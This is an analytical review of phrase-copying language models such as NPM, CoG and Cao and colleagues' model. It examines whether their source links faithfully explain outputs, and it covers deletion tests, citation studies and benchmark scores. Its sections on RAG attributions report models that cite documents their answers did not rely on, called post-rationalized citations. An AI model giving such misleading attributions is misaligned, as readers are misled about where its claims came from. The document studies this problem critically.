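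### Citations attached to phrases

Liu and colleagues' model takes phrases from documents retrieved for each text and adds them to GPT-2's vocabulary. It gives every occurrence of a phrase the same vector, so it can't choose between the phrase's sources by itself.

Liu and colleagues do not give an attribution ratio in their main results, but their measurements allow an estimate. The model's texts average 127.7 ordinary tokens and took an average of 101.4 steps to write, so phrases saved about 26 steps per text. Phrases in their tests have two to eight tokens. The copied share of the text should therefore lie between 24 percent, if every phrase had eight tokens, and 41 percent, if every phrase had two.

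This share is modest partly because of how the researchers trained the model. They left at least five ordinary tokens between any two phrases in the training text so that the model would learn to switch between copying and writing. Since most of the training phrases were two to five words long, phrases could cover little more than half of the text.

To produce citations, Liu and colleagues attach a document number to each phrase before adding it to the vocabulary. If "dynamic vocabulary" appears in documents 1 and 2, it gets two entries, one with each number. When the model copies an entry, it outputs the citation along with the phrase.

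The test used ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, with three documents per question and TinyLlama as the language model. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by the documents they cite, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama alone | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| With all short runs of words as phrases | 9.8% | 29.3% |
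| With grammatical phrases only | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| Same model without phrases | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Copying makes a large difference here, but most of that difference disappears with a table of grammatical phrases like the one Cao and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger collection offers more phrases that fit the text. Yet even the best version reaches a precision of only 29 percent. Each number attached to a phrase correctly identifies a document that contains it, so most of the failures occur because the document does not support the sentence the model built around the phrase.

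### The designs side by side

The table lists the estimates and published figures. The ranges for CoG, Cao and colleagues' model and the dynamic vocabulary depend on the assumptions above.

| Design | Fallback when nothing fits | Share of text copied | What can serve as the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | none | 100%, but only in blanks | all retrieved occurrences of the string |
| CoG | 50,257 vocabulary tokens | at least 68% with greedy search, 80% with sampling | the chosen occurrence and its document |
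| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2's vocabulary | 11%, or at least 20%, at the best MAUVE score | the chosen occurrence and its Wikipedia block |
| NEST | Llama-2-Chat | 33.2% to 95.5% | the passage of the strongest neighbour |
| CD-LM | any ordinary language model | 25% to 43% of model passes saved with self-written chunks | the stored chunk, which the model may have written itself |
| Dynamic vocabulary | GPT-2's or TinyLlama's vocabulary | about 24% to 41% with GPT-2 | a document number, if attached to the phrase |

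## What a copied phrase explains and what it leaves unexplained

A link from the answer "Thessaloniki" to a passage about Saint Demetrius can't by itself show whether the model gave that answer because of the passage, though a reader who sees the link will probably assume it did.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. They describe systems in which an extra component writes a reason for each decision. The component learns from reasons that people wrote, so its reasons sound human, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation behind the decision. This could do harm in court, where a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will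 reoffend, accept the reason printed beside it, and never learn that the model relied on something else.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the odd highlights would make them doubt the wrong answers, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing any answer. Source links could help readers in the same way, even if they don't explain the answers, as long as wrong answers tend to come with links to odd documents.

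For such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as erasing the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem".

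Another approach is to build models that need no separate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that models designed to be interpretable give more faithful explanations than methods that try to explain an opaque model afterwards. Copying models look like good candidates. In *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025) list attribution with each prediction as one benefit of keeping text in a store that the model consults as it runs.

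Jacovi and Goldberg advise against taking Rudin's argument at face value. They argue that a method described as "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other explanation method. Attention weights were once considered inherently interpretable, until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect a model's reasoning.

### Origin, choice and support

People who ask where "Thessaloniki" came from may want to know which text the model copied it from (its origin), why the model chose it rather than "Athens" (the reason for the choice), or whether that text backs up the finished sentence (support).

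A link from a copied phrase to its source shows where the phrase came from. Whether an explanation is faithful depends mostly on whether it correctly describes why the model chose that phrase. A reader can check whether the source supports what the model wrote by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the model.

NPM's own example shows how the answers about origin, support and choice can differ. The part of the source passage that Min and colleagues print mentions the church and calls Saint Demetrius "the patron saint of Thessaloniki". The origin is correct because the name Thessaloniki occurs there. The support is incomplete because the printed words do not state where the church is, although a saint's city is a good guess. NPM may have chosen the name because of the sentence about the patron saint or because its encoder had learned the church's location during training,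 and the link to the source would look the same in either case.

### What the design guarantees

NPM provides the best case for copying as an explanation. Because it has no fixed vocabulary, it could not have produced "Thessaloniki" if the corpus had not contained the name. We know this from the model's design, without an experiment.

An ordinary model offers nothing comparable. The name may have appeared in thousands of its training documents, and nobody can list the ones it needed to produce the answer. Passages in the prompt don't help much either, because the model might have written the name without them.

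NPM's last step can also be inspected. A string's score is a sum with one term for each retrieved occurrence, and each term depends only on the query and on that occurrence's own vectors. The occurrences therefore contribute independently to the sum, and a list of them with their terms shows exactly how the winning string got its score. By contrast, heat maps, which colour the words of an input by importance, assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that critics have questioned this assumption with good reason.

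NPM could print the same list for the runner-up, using numbers it has already computed. This could make its explanation contrastive, meaning that it shows why one outcome occurred and not another. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), draws on research into how people explain things to argue that a useful explanation must be contrastive.

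Still, the guarantee that the corpus contained the string explains less than it seems to. GPT-2 can only output tokens in its vocabulary, but nobody would explain why it wrote "cheap" by pointing to the vocabulary entry. A defender of NPM can answer that a corpus entry, unlike a vocabulary entry, has a context that affects its score. The explanation then has to come from the influence of that context, not just the presence of the string.

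### One named source, many copies

"Thessaloniki" appears in many Wikipedia articles, and the guarantee covers all of them together. It does not cover the particular article behind the link.

Suppose NPM retrieves five occurrences of a string, which contribute 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 to its score, for a total of 24. The runner-up string scores 15. If the system names the strongest occurrence as the source, that occurrence accounts for a quarter of the winning score. Without it, the string would still win by 18 to 15, assuming no further occurrences entered the list. The output therefore did not depend on any single occurrence, including the named source. Deleting the two strongest would lower the string's score to 13 and change the output.

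There is a stronger case for crediting the named source in CoG and the model by Cao and colleagues, because each occurrence of a phrase is a separate candidate and the model picks one. But if that occurrence had been missing, the model might have taken the same words from the next-best copy.

The choice of source passage does not affect the text that follows a copied phrase. Both models split the phrase into tokens before processing it, so "a powerful message" leads to the same continuation whether it came from a law journal or a song review. When CoG samples, the choice also depends partly on a random draw, which no property of the passage can explain.

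A system could show every retrieved occurrence with its weight. In the example, the reader would see five links with shares of about 25, 21, 21, 17 and 17 percent. For NPM, this would faithfully describe the final step. But the list could have thousands of entries, and few readers would get through it. The system could shorten it to the smallest group of occurrences whose removal would change the output, which in the example is a group of two. I think this group would explain the choice of string better than the single strongest match, though finding it takes extra computation.

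### When the model could have written the words itself

In a hybrid model, which can copy phrases or generate individual tokens, removing a phrase from the corpus doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer write it. If every copy of "Magic Roundabout" disappeared from the corpus, CoG could still spell the name with vocabulary tokens. CoG and Cao and colleagues' model both take their prefix encoder from GPT-2, which had learned from a large amount of text before either model had a phrase table. The model might therefore have written the same words without the copied source, in which case the link only cites a matching passage after the fact.

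The system can estimate how much the phrase mattered. If copying a name in one step has a probability of 0.04 and spelling it from tokens has a probability of 0.01, copying accounts for 80 percent of the name's total probability. Cao and colleagues already add up the probabilities of such paths to score multiple-choice answers, but they do not report how much of each total comes from phrases. The share differs somewhat from the effect of removing the phrase, because the softmax would then spread the phrase's probability over the remaining candidates.

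NPM has a less obvious version of this problem. It can't produce a name that is missing from its corpus, but its weights may still hold the relevant fact. Min and colleagues trained it partly on the English Wikipedia of August 2019, and used the same edition as its corpus for most of the factual tests. The encoder may therefore have learned where the church is from the same article it later retrieves. If so, NPM might have answered just as well by copying "Thessaloniki" from a football report. Changing the corpus while keeping the weights fixed can help separate the influence of the corpus from that of the weights, and the next section covers such experiments.

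### Similarity that people may not share

Even a complete list of occurrences and their weights doesn't explain why those occurrences scored highly, because the scores depend on vectors from an opaque neural network. A reader who compares the source with the output will usually find some resemblance and take it as the reason for the match.

Research on images gives grounds for doubt. ProtoPNet is an image classifier that compares parts of a photo with prototypes, each of which corresponds to a patch of a real training image. It can show its user which part of a bird looks like which stored patch. A copying model does something similar when it displays a retrieved passage. In both cases, the stored example is real and the system used its vector.

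Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues point out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that such an explanation works only if the network and people agree on what is similar. They trained three versions of ProtoPNet on bird photos and tested this agreement in both directions.

In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with photos in which the network had sensibly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. It still classified all the altered photos correctly, even though its explanations had become absurd.

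The other experiment used image compression instead of specially designed noise. The researchers compressed the training photos of 100 randomly chosen bird species, half of the total, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. After training, they tested the network on compressed photos of these species and then on the uncompressed originals. The two versions look almost the same to people, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the originals, and accuracy fell too. The network had been using traces of the compression to help identify the species, and the displayed prototypes did not reveal this.

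House style, formatting or a stock opening sentence could have the same effect in text. A phrase vector can also reflect any part of the surrounding passage, up to 256 tokens in CoG, so the match could depend on something three sentences away from the copied words. A reader who looks only at the sentence with those words would miss it.

These results do not transfer directly to text, which consists of separate words and so cannot be altered by an invisible amount. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this makes such robustness tests difficult for language. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images makes the explanations more robust but somewhat reduces the model's accuracy. The papers on NPM, CoG and Cao and colleagues' model report no comparable test, so it remains unknown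 how closely these models' encoders match people's judgments of similarity.

A defender can also reply, as Jacovi and Goldberg themselves point out, that no explanation of a large network is perfectly faithful. An explanation that people can read has to leave something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. By that standard, a source link could be faithful enough for tracing a quotation but not for explaining why the model chose it.

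### Documents selected in advance

A retrieval step often removes most of the corpus before the phrase search begins. BM25 narrows it to three passages for NPM on factual questions, and DPR narrows it to 1,024 documents for CoG. A list of the best phrases within that selection can't show why the rest of the corpus was excluded.

Jacovi and Goldberg studied a similar arrangement in text classifiers, where a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else, but the selector may already have made the decision. In an invented review, the writer finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector could decide on the basis of "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which people would accept as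 a reason. The predictor would then reach the selector's decision, and the user would not see that it was based on "Iran".

The positions of the selected words can also carry information about a classifier's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess those decisions from the positions alone. On film reviews with two possible labels, where chance is 50 percent, the network guessed correctly 69.1 percent of the time for a classifier whose selector and predictor were trained together, and 54.2 percent for a design that trains them separately. They stress that this shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the positions, not that they did.

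Hidden signals of this kind seem unlikely in copying models. BM25 is a fixed formula, and CoG uses a ready-made version of DPR, so neither retriever was trained to send signals to the phrase model. A more realistic concern is that retrieval may largely determine the answer before the phrase model chooses a phrase. For example, if "Thessaloniki" is the only city in the three passages that BM25 finds, the phrase model has no other city to copy.

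How serious this is depends on the search tool. BM25's choice is easy to explain because the system can list the words shared by the question and the passage, with their weights. DPR is another neural network, so CoG's choices depend on two opaque comparisons in a row. To dispute an output, a user may need to argue that the model didn't use a relevant document, so the system would have to list the documents DPR left out.

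Cao and colleagues avoid the document search, but their rules for the phrase table also exclude most phrases in advance. People can read these rules, however. For example, the ban on single words is a simple and entirely faithful explanation of why the model did not copy "Thessaloniki" by itself.

### "Cheap" in two reviews

Min and colleagues use two product reviews to illustrate how NPM handles context. "Cheap" means inexpensive in the first review and of very poor quality in the second. RoBERTa labels both reviews positive, while NPM labels the first positive and the second negative. For each review, the paper shows a retrieved context that uses "cheap" in the same sense. The retrieved word is "awesome" for the first review and "broken" for the second.

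A single context explains very little of why NPM chose a label, because the model may add up thousands of occurrences to choose it. Suppose 1,000 occurrences count as positive and 800 as negative, and all are equally similar except for one positive occurrence that is 3 points closer at both ends. The classification rule uses a temperature of 5, so that occurrence weighs about 3.3 times as much as any other. But it supplies only a third of one percent of the positive total, and the label would be the same without it.

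The example gives better evidence about the encoder. Min and colleagues report that the two uses of "cheap" have high similarity in RoBERTa and low similarity in NPM, so NPM's vectors separate the senses in this case. That difference may not have produced the correct label, because a complaint is likely to contain other signs of displeasure. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" or "shoddy" and leaving the rest of the review unchanged would help settle this, but they do not report such a test. RoBERTa also labeled one of the two reviews correctly, so NPM's advantage here is a single review.

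### A diagnosis near chance level

Cao and colleagues present the medical question about the solitary 16-year-old girl as a demonstration of their model's interpretability. The explanation is plausible because her habits fit the retrieved passage on schizoid personality disorder well.

However, the search also returned a passage on schizotypal personality disorder that fits almost as well. It describes a need for social isolation and discomfort with close relationships. It also mentions odd behaviour and thinking, whereas the girl in the question has "organized and logical" thinking. A doctor would use this difference to tell the two disorders apart, but the example gives no sign that the encoder did. It retrieved passages on both, and the wrong disorder was ruled out only because it was not among the four answers.

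The wording of the passages may also explain the match. Both retrieved phrases are disorder names that start a definition and are followed by "is characterized by", and the question ends by asking for the most likely diagnosis. The encoder may have matched that request with the names of disorders in such definitions, and given the girl's symptoms less weight than a human reader would.

It is also unclear whether the phrase changed the answer. Suppose the model gives the schizoid option a probability of 0.010 when generating it token by token, and gives the best rival 0.012. If the retrieved phrase adds 0.005, the schizoid option rises to 0.015 and the model's answer changes from wrong to right. But if the tokens alone gave 0.015, the model would have answered correctly without the phrase. Cao and colleagues do not report these probabilities.

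The question comes from Med-USMILE, a set of US medical exam questions with four options each, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The model scores 25.69 percent with phrases and 24.80 percent without them. On the test set's 1,273 questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is about 1.2 points, so both results are well within the range expected from guessing. A phrase table three times as large raised accuracy to 27.87 percent, which is harder to attribute to luck, but most answers were still wrong.

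A good explanation of one correct answer is weak evidence for the method here. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation method must work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. The model gets about three in four of these questions wrong, and for some of those the search may have returned an equally persuasive passage about the wrong disease. Readers would have learned more about the method from a few such cases than from the one success.

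### Accurate fragments and unsupported sentences

Even if a system solved all these problems and could show exactly why it chose each phrase, the finished text could still be wrong, because a source supports a phrase only in its original context.

CoG's text about *Dune* shows how a copied phrase can lose its source's support when a new sentence gives it a different subject. The model continues "The Dune film was released" with a phrase about the US cinema release and then with "and was extremely well-received by critics and audiences". The second phrase names no film. If it came from an article about a different film, it would be accurate there and the link would lead to the exact words, but the article would not be evidence of how critics received *Dune*.

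The last copied phrase has the same weakness. It begins with "the film", which refers to whatever film its own document discusses, and several films can premiere at the same festival. Between the copied phrases, CoG adds "Before that" and a comma from its vocabulary, which places the premiere before the cinema release. The order is correct, since the premiere is dated September and the release October, but no source document states it in those words. Joining two copied phrases can therefore create a claim that neither source contains.

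Lan and colleagues found an error of this kind in CoG's output. The model copied "106 km/h" and later "75 mph", taking the second figure from a document about sustained winds of at least 120 km/h (75 mph). The conversion is correct in that document, but 106 km/h is about 66 mph. A reader who checked only whether the linked document contained "75 mph" would miss the error.

Showing the whole source sentence beside each copied phrase would expose many such errors. A reader would see "120 km/h" in front of "75 mph", or the title of another film. Copying longer phrases would also help, because a complete sentence is more likely to include its own subject. But a system that can copy only whole sentences has far fewer ways to continue a text, and even a complete sentence may begin with "He" or "The film" instead of a name.

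A person or another model therefore still has to check separately whether all the sources the finished statement draws on support it, including the connections it makes between copied phrases.

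## Changing the corpus to test what the output depends on

One way to test whether an output depends on the corpus is to change the corpus and rerun the model with the same weights and input. If the output differs, the change to the corpus caused the difference. NPM, CoG and Cao and colleagues' model have all been tested this way by their developers, who replaced the corpus, enlarged it or removed the phrases.

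### Two editions of Wikipedia

Min and colleagues ran NPM with the August 2019 edition of Wikipedia as its corpus, and then with the August 2022 edition. Each test item is a sentence that ends in a blank, such as "Contributor Covenant is developed by ___". They sorted the facts being tested into an unchanged set and a changed set, and used up to 3,000 from each.

Switching to the newer edition of the corpus raised the share of exactly right answers from 2.9 to 17.5 percent on the changed facts, but only from 18.9 to 19.5 percent on the unchanged ones. NPM's encoder was trained on text published by August 2019, so its weights are very unlikely to have supplied the new answers.

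The changed set also includes facts that appear only in the 2022 edition. The older corpus may not have contained some of these answers, in which case NPM could not have given them. The rise from 2.9 to 17.5 may therefore come both from correcting outdated answers and from answering questions that the older corpus didn't cover.

The score on unchanged facts could also have stayed level even though many answers changed. About four in five answers were wrong with either edition, and the wrong answers may have differed between editions. Counting changed outputs would measure dependence on the corpus better than accuracy does.

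Models given retrieved passages in their prompt adapted just as well. T5, about twice NPM's size, went from 3.0 to 20.1 percent on the changed facts. With the 2022 edition, all four prompted models did better on changed facts than on unchanged ones, while NPM did slightly worse. Perhaps its encoder, trained on the 2019 edition, is still biased towards the older contexts. But the two sets of facts may differ in other ways, such as the number of rare names, which NPM handles better than the other models.

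Min and colleagues also varied the size of the corpus from 41 million tokens, or 5 percent of the 2019 Wikipedia, to the full 810 million. Scores on factual questions rose strongly with size. Part of this increase follows from the design, because the smallest corpus lacks 95 percent of the text and therefore many of the right answers.

### Legal documents and a larger encyclopedia

Lan and colleagues trained CoG on WikiText-103 and then replaced its corpus with English legal documents, without further training. With nucleus sampling, CoG reached a MAUVE score of 28.14, which is 1.29 points above the 26.85 of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same documents. The 2.93-point lead given in the paper is over GPT-2 without the legal fine-tuning. With greedy search, the fine-tuned model scored higher than CoG, 23.00 to 21.31.

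Human graders preferred CoG's legal text in 52 percent of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 36 percent. If they judged 100 prompts, as they did for the Wikipedia articles, two equally good models would show a gap that wide by chance about one time in ten.

The comparison shows that CoG can use an unfamiliar corpus, but it doesn't measure what the swap changed, because Lan and colleagues do not give CoG's score on the same legal prompts with its old Wikipedia corpus. GPT-2 already scored 25.21 on these prompts without training on the legal documents.

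Adding a Wikipedia collection of over 3 billion words to CoG's corpus raised its MAUVE score on ordinary articles from 26.14 to 26.97 with sampling, but lowered it from 26.01 to 24.68 with greedy search. Adding less than 1 percent of the collection, at most about 30 million words on top of CoG's original 100 million, made hardly any difference. CoG still searches only 1,024 documents at a time, so a larger corpus mainly makes it more likely that those documents suit the prefix.

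### More phrases, fewer phrases, none

Cao and colleagues tripled the size of the phrase table by restoring phrases that their rules had filtered out. They also ran the model with no phrases, leaving it only vocabulary tokens. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers on their five sets of multiple-choice questions.

| | No phrases | Usual table | Tripled table |
|---|---|---|---|
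| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 28.63 | 34.27 | 39.59 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 23.73 | 36.27 | 37.07 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 22.51 | 28.27 | 27.14 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 27.42 | 29.44 | 31.63 |
| Med-USMILE (medicine) | 24.80 | 25.69 | 27.87 |

Every score falls without phrases, though the drop on Med-USMILE is too small to mean much. Tripling the table helps on four of the five sets. The loss on ARC-Challenge is about 13 questions out of 1,172, which could easily be chance. The 5.3-point gain on TruthfulQA is harder to attribute to chance.

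The benefit of phrases doesn't depend on what GPT-2 had learned beforehand. When Cao and colleagues trained the model from random starting weights, it answered 35.20 percent of the OpenbookQA questions correctly with phrases and 21.87 percent without.

They also replaced the table of 137 million phrases with one of only 3 million, taken from a small collection of texts on medical terms. Accuracy rose from 29.44 to 29.50 percent on MedMCQA and from 25.69 to 26.38 percent on Med-USMILE. These gains amount to only a few questions, but the smaller table did at least as well as the larger one, so most of the Wikipedia phrases apparently contributed nothing to these tests. However, all the scores were close to guessing, so no phrases could have contributed much.

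It is less clear that the sources' contexts produced the gains. The match between a question and a retrieved answer might depend mostly on the words of the phrase itself. A useful comparison would keep the same phrases in the table but have the encoder compute each vector from the phrase alone, without the surrounding text. If accuracy stayed the same, the contexts would not explain the gains.

These experiments show that the outputs depend on the corpus as a whole, but they change too much at once to show that a named source caused a particular phrase. A new edition of Wikipedia changes the linked article, all the competing articles and the passages that BM25 selects.

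### Deleting a single source

To test whether an output depends on the named source, a researcher would collect outputs and record the occurrence behind each copied phrase. For each phrase, they would delete only that occurrence, rerun the model on the same prefix, and count how often the text changes. The test takes little compute because the encoder processes each passage separately, so the remaining vectors stay valid.

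A researcher can delete the source of a copied phrase and run the model again. The output needed that source only if the model now writes different words, rather than getting the same ones from another copy or from its vocabulary. As a control, the researcher should also delete occurrences that scored almost as high but that the model did not choose, to see how much any deletion disturbs the text. Greedy search would prevent differences caused by random sampling.

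For one step of CoG, the effect on the probabilities follows from arithmetic, as long as the document search returns the same documents. If all occurrences of a string have a total probability of $P$, and the named one has probability $p$, then deleting it leaves the string with

$$P' = \frac{P - p}{1 - p}$$

because the softmax spreads the lost probability over the remaining candidates. Suppose a string has three occurrences, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the strongest, its total falls from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The named source accounted for half of the string's probability, but the string loses less than a third of it.

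In Cao and colleagues' model, deleting one copy of a phrase can even cause the model to use another copy that it had rejected. Suppose one copy has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3. Only the first passes the threshold of 0.4. If that copy is deleted, the other's probability rises to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and it passes. The reader would see the same words with a different source.

A variant of the test keeps the phrase and rewrites the text around it. For instance, the passage about Saint Demetrius could become one about a football club in Thessaloniki. The encoder would then process the rewritten passage. If NPM still gave this occurrence of the phrase about the same score for the question about the church, the sentence about the patron saint was not the reason for the match.

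It is unclear whether anyone has run either version on a phrase-copying model. The experiments described above on NPM, CoG and Cao and colleagues' model all change the corpus in bulk.

### What happens when researchers edit cited passages

The closest evidence comes from ordinary models that read passages in their prompt and cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the document supports the statement and causally influenced it. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees is "post-rationalizing", and its citation can be correct but misrepresent where the answer came from.

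They propose that changing the relevant information in a cited document should change the statement or the way the model reaches it. Their experiment tests a different condition, that the model should not cite irrelevant documents. They took short statements from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, and appended them to other documents. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases if the document was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else.

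Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 percent of citations are post-rationalized, which is more than the experiment supports. The figure is the share of planted statements that drew a citation, and it may be a poor estimate of the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful. The experiment does show that matching words are often enough to attract a citation.

A researcher could test a copying model the same way, by appending "Thessaloniki" to an unrelated passage and checking whether the model copies it from there. An encoder that uses context well should give the planted name a poor score.

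In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer depended on the retrieved passages. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had followed the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. They ran this test on 800 questions per model.

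| Model | Answers from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Most answers followed the passages, but a citation was not evidence that an answer had. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim also failed to distinguish answers that followed the passages from those that didn't.

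How often a model answers from memory depends on how the researchers edit the text. The table shows results for years shifted by 18 to 40. With a shift of only 2 to 5 years, the 14B model answered from memory 8.5 percent of the time, and with a shift of 120 to 200 years, 17.6 percent. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues forgot to edit the passage titles. A model could then read the original year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" above a text that said 2029, and the researchers counted its answer as memory. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates. A deletion test on a copying model could go wrong in a similar way if another copy of the phrase remained elsewhere in the same article.

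The 7B model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of these cases. So a model can store a fact and still take its answer from the text. This is relevant to the concern that NPM's encoder may already store the facts it retrieves, although NPM works differently enough that the proportion might not hold for it.

Abbas and colleagues changed the number in every passage at once, so their test has the same limit as the Wikipedia swap, on a smaller scale. It shows that an answer came from the retrieved text, but if three passages gave the same year, it can't show which of them the answer depended on.

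Removing passages one at a time can test which ones the output depends on, but the results can be hard to interpret. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited the right two documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. This is a single example, and the citations can change without the answer changing.

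Abbas and colleagues found that the effect of removing a passage was only a weak indicator of whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. They argue that when several passages contain the same information, the model can give the same answer after losing any one of them, wherever the answer came from.

By the same reasoning, if deleting the source of a copied phrase doesn't change the output, that shows only that the source was replaceable; the link to it would still be correct.

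### Removing text on request

Deletion is also useful when authors want their books removed from a system, or when people want their personal details removed. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed for such requests. SILO builds on kNN-LM, so it doesn't output whole phrases. Its main version uses a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and text. Copyrighted books, news and other sensitive text go into the datastore, which the model uses only when it runs. A text deleted from the datastore can no longer contribute to any prediction.

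Min and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter novels. For each of the seven books, they measured how well SILO predicted the text with and without the other six in its datastore. The average perplexity was 12.9 with the six novels and 16.5 without them, compared with 17.4 for the model with no datastore. Deleting the novels removed 80 percent of the datastore's benefit, and the rest must have come from the other books in it.

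This test deletes one author's work, and the result is clear because the researchers had kept the novels out of the training data. NPM and CoG, however, usually search text they were also trained on. Deleting an article from either model's corpus therefore removes its phrases from the possible outputs but leaves whatever the model learned from it in training.

NPM has no vocabulary to use when a phrase is missing from the corpus, so an operator could still block a person's name completely by deleting every occurrence of it there. The operator would have to find every copy, including quotations in other documents, and would also block the name for anyone who shares it.

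The two lines of work conflict on copyright. Lan and colleagues warn against using documents with strict copyright protection or private information in CoG's corpus. SILO puts such text in its datastore because an operator can credit it and remove it there. Min and colleagues argue that being able to do this could strengthen a defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without a licence. They acknowledge that an operator may still need permission, and that SILO does not by itself prevent the model from reproducing protected text.

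CoG's developers have more reason to be cautious, since their model copies phrases from its sources word for word. Deleting a document prevents future copying from it but doesn't remove copies from text the model has already written.

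## What the models score on facts, classification and free text

The main results for NPM, CoG and Cao and colleagues' model date from 2022 to 2024, and the largest ordinary model they include is GPT-3, from 2020. These results can show what copying adds to a small model, but not how a copying model would rank against the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-3.

### Classifying text without labelled examples

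In 2022, NPM averaged 76.4 percent on nine classification tests. Min and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples, so each model picked the label whose words best fit the blank. GPT-3 averaged 69.5 percent, and the next-best model, a version of GPT-2 with a kNN-LM datastore and about twice NPM's parameters, averaged 73.4 percent.

The GPT-3 figure includes a correction called PMI, which compares how likely a label is after the text with how likely it is without the text, so that GPT-3 doesn't favor a label just because it is a common word. Without PMI, GPT-3 averages 60.2, so the correction raises its average by more than the gap between GPT-3 and NPM.

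NPM's lead also depends on which corpus it searched. For five sets of reviews and for Subj, the corpus came from film and product review sites. For two tests of topics and one of whether a sentence follows from another, it was a mix of Wikipedia and news. The averages for the two groups look quite different:

| | GPT-3 with PMI | RoBERTa | GPT-2 with kNN-LM | NPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and Subj (six tests) | 72.0 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 82.8 |
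| Topics and inference (three tests) | 64.6 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| All nine | 69.5 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 76.4 |

GPT-3 is slightly ahead of NPM on each of the three tests in the second row. NPM's advantage over GPT-3 comes entirely from the first group, where RoBERTa already beats GPT-3 by almost 8 points without a corpus. NPM starts from RoBERTa's weights, so most of its advantage probably comes from the type of network rather than from copying.

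About half of NPM's lead over GPT-2 with kNN-LM comes from Subj, where NPM scored 75.5 against 62.5. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because Min and colleagues took the kNN-LM score from an earlier paper but wrote their own prompt for Subj. The prompt may matter a great deal, since RoBERTa scored 67.6 on Subj in their test and 51.4 in an earlier one.

Labelled data helps classification far more than copying does. After training on the full labelled sets, RoBERTa scores 95.0 percent on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and 97.0 percent on Subj. Without that training, NPM scores 87.2 and 75.5 percent.

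### Facts and rare names

NPM's rank on factual questions depends on how the test poses them. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right. "With passages" means the prompt included up to five passages found by BM25; NPM searched the best three.

| | NPM | GPT-3 | GPT-3 with passages | T5 3B with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (sentences with a blank) | 34.5 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 21.6 |
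| Google-RE (sentences with a blank) | 27.9 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 18.5 |
| KAMEL (facts put as questions) | 15.6 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| TriviaQA | 32.2 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| Natural Questions | 10.8 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 10.8 |

NPM does best on fill-in-the-blank sentences, the format it was trained on. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scores 17 points higher than NPM without retrieving any text.

Min and colleagues write that on the last three tests NPM consistently beats models 37 times its size, with or without passages, but their figures include exceptions. With passages, OPT-13B scored 34.0 on TriviaQA, and the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 11.2 on Natural Questions.

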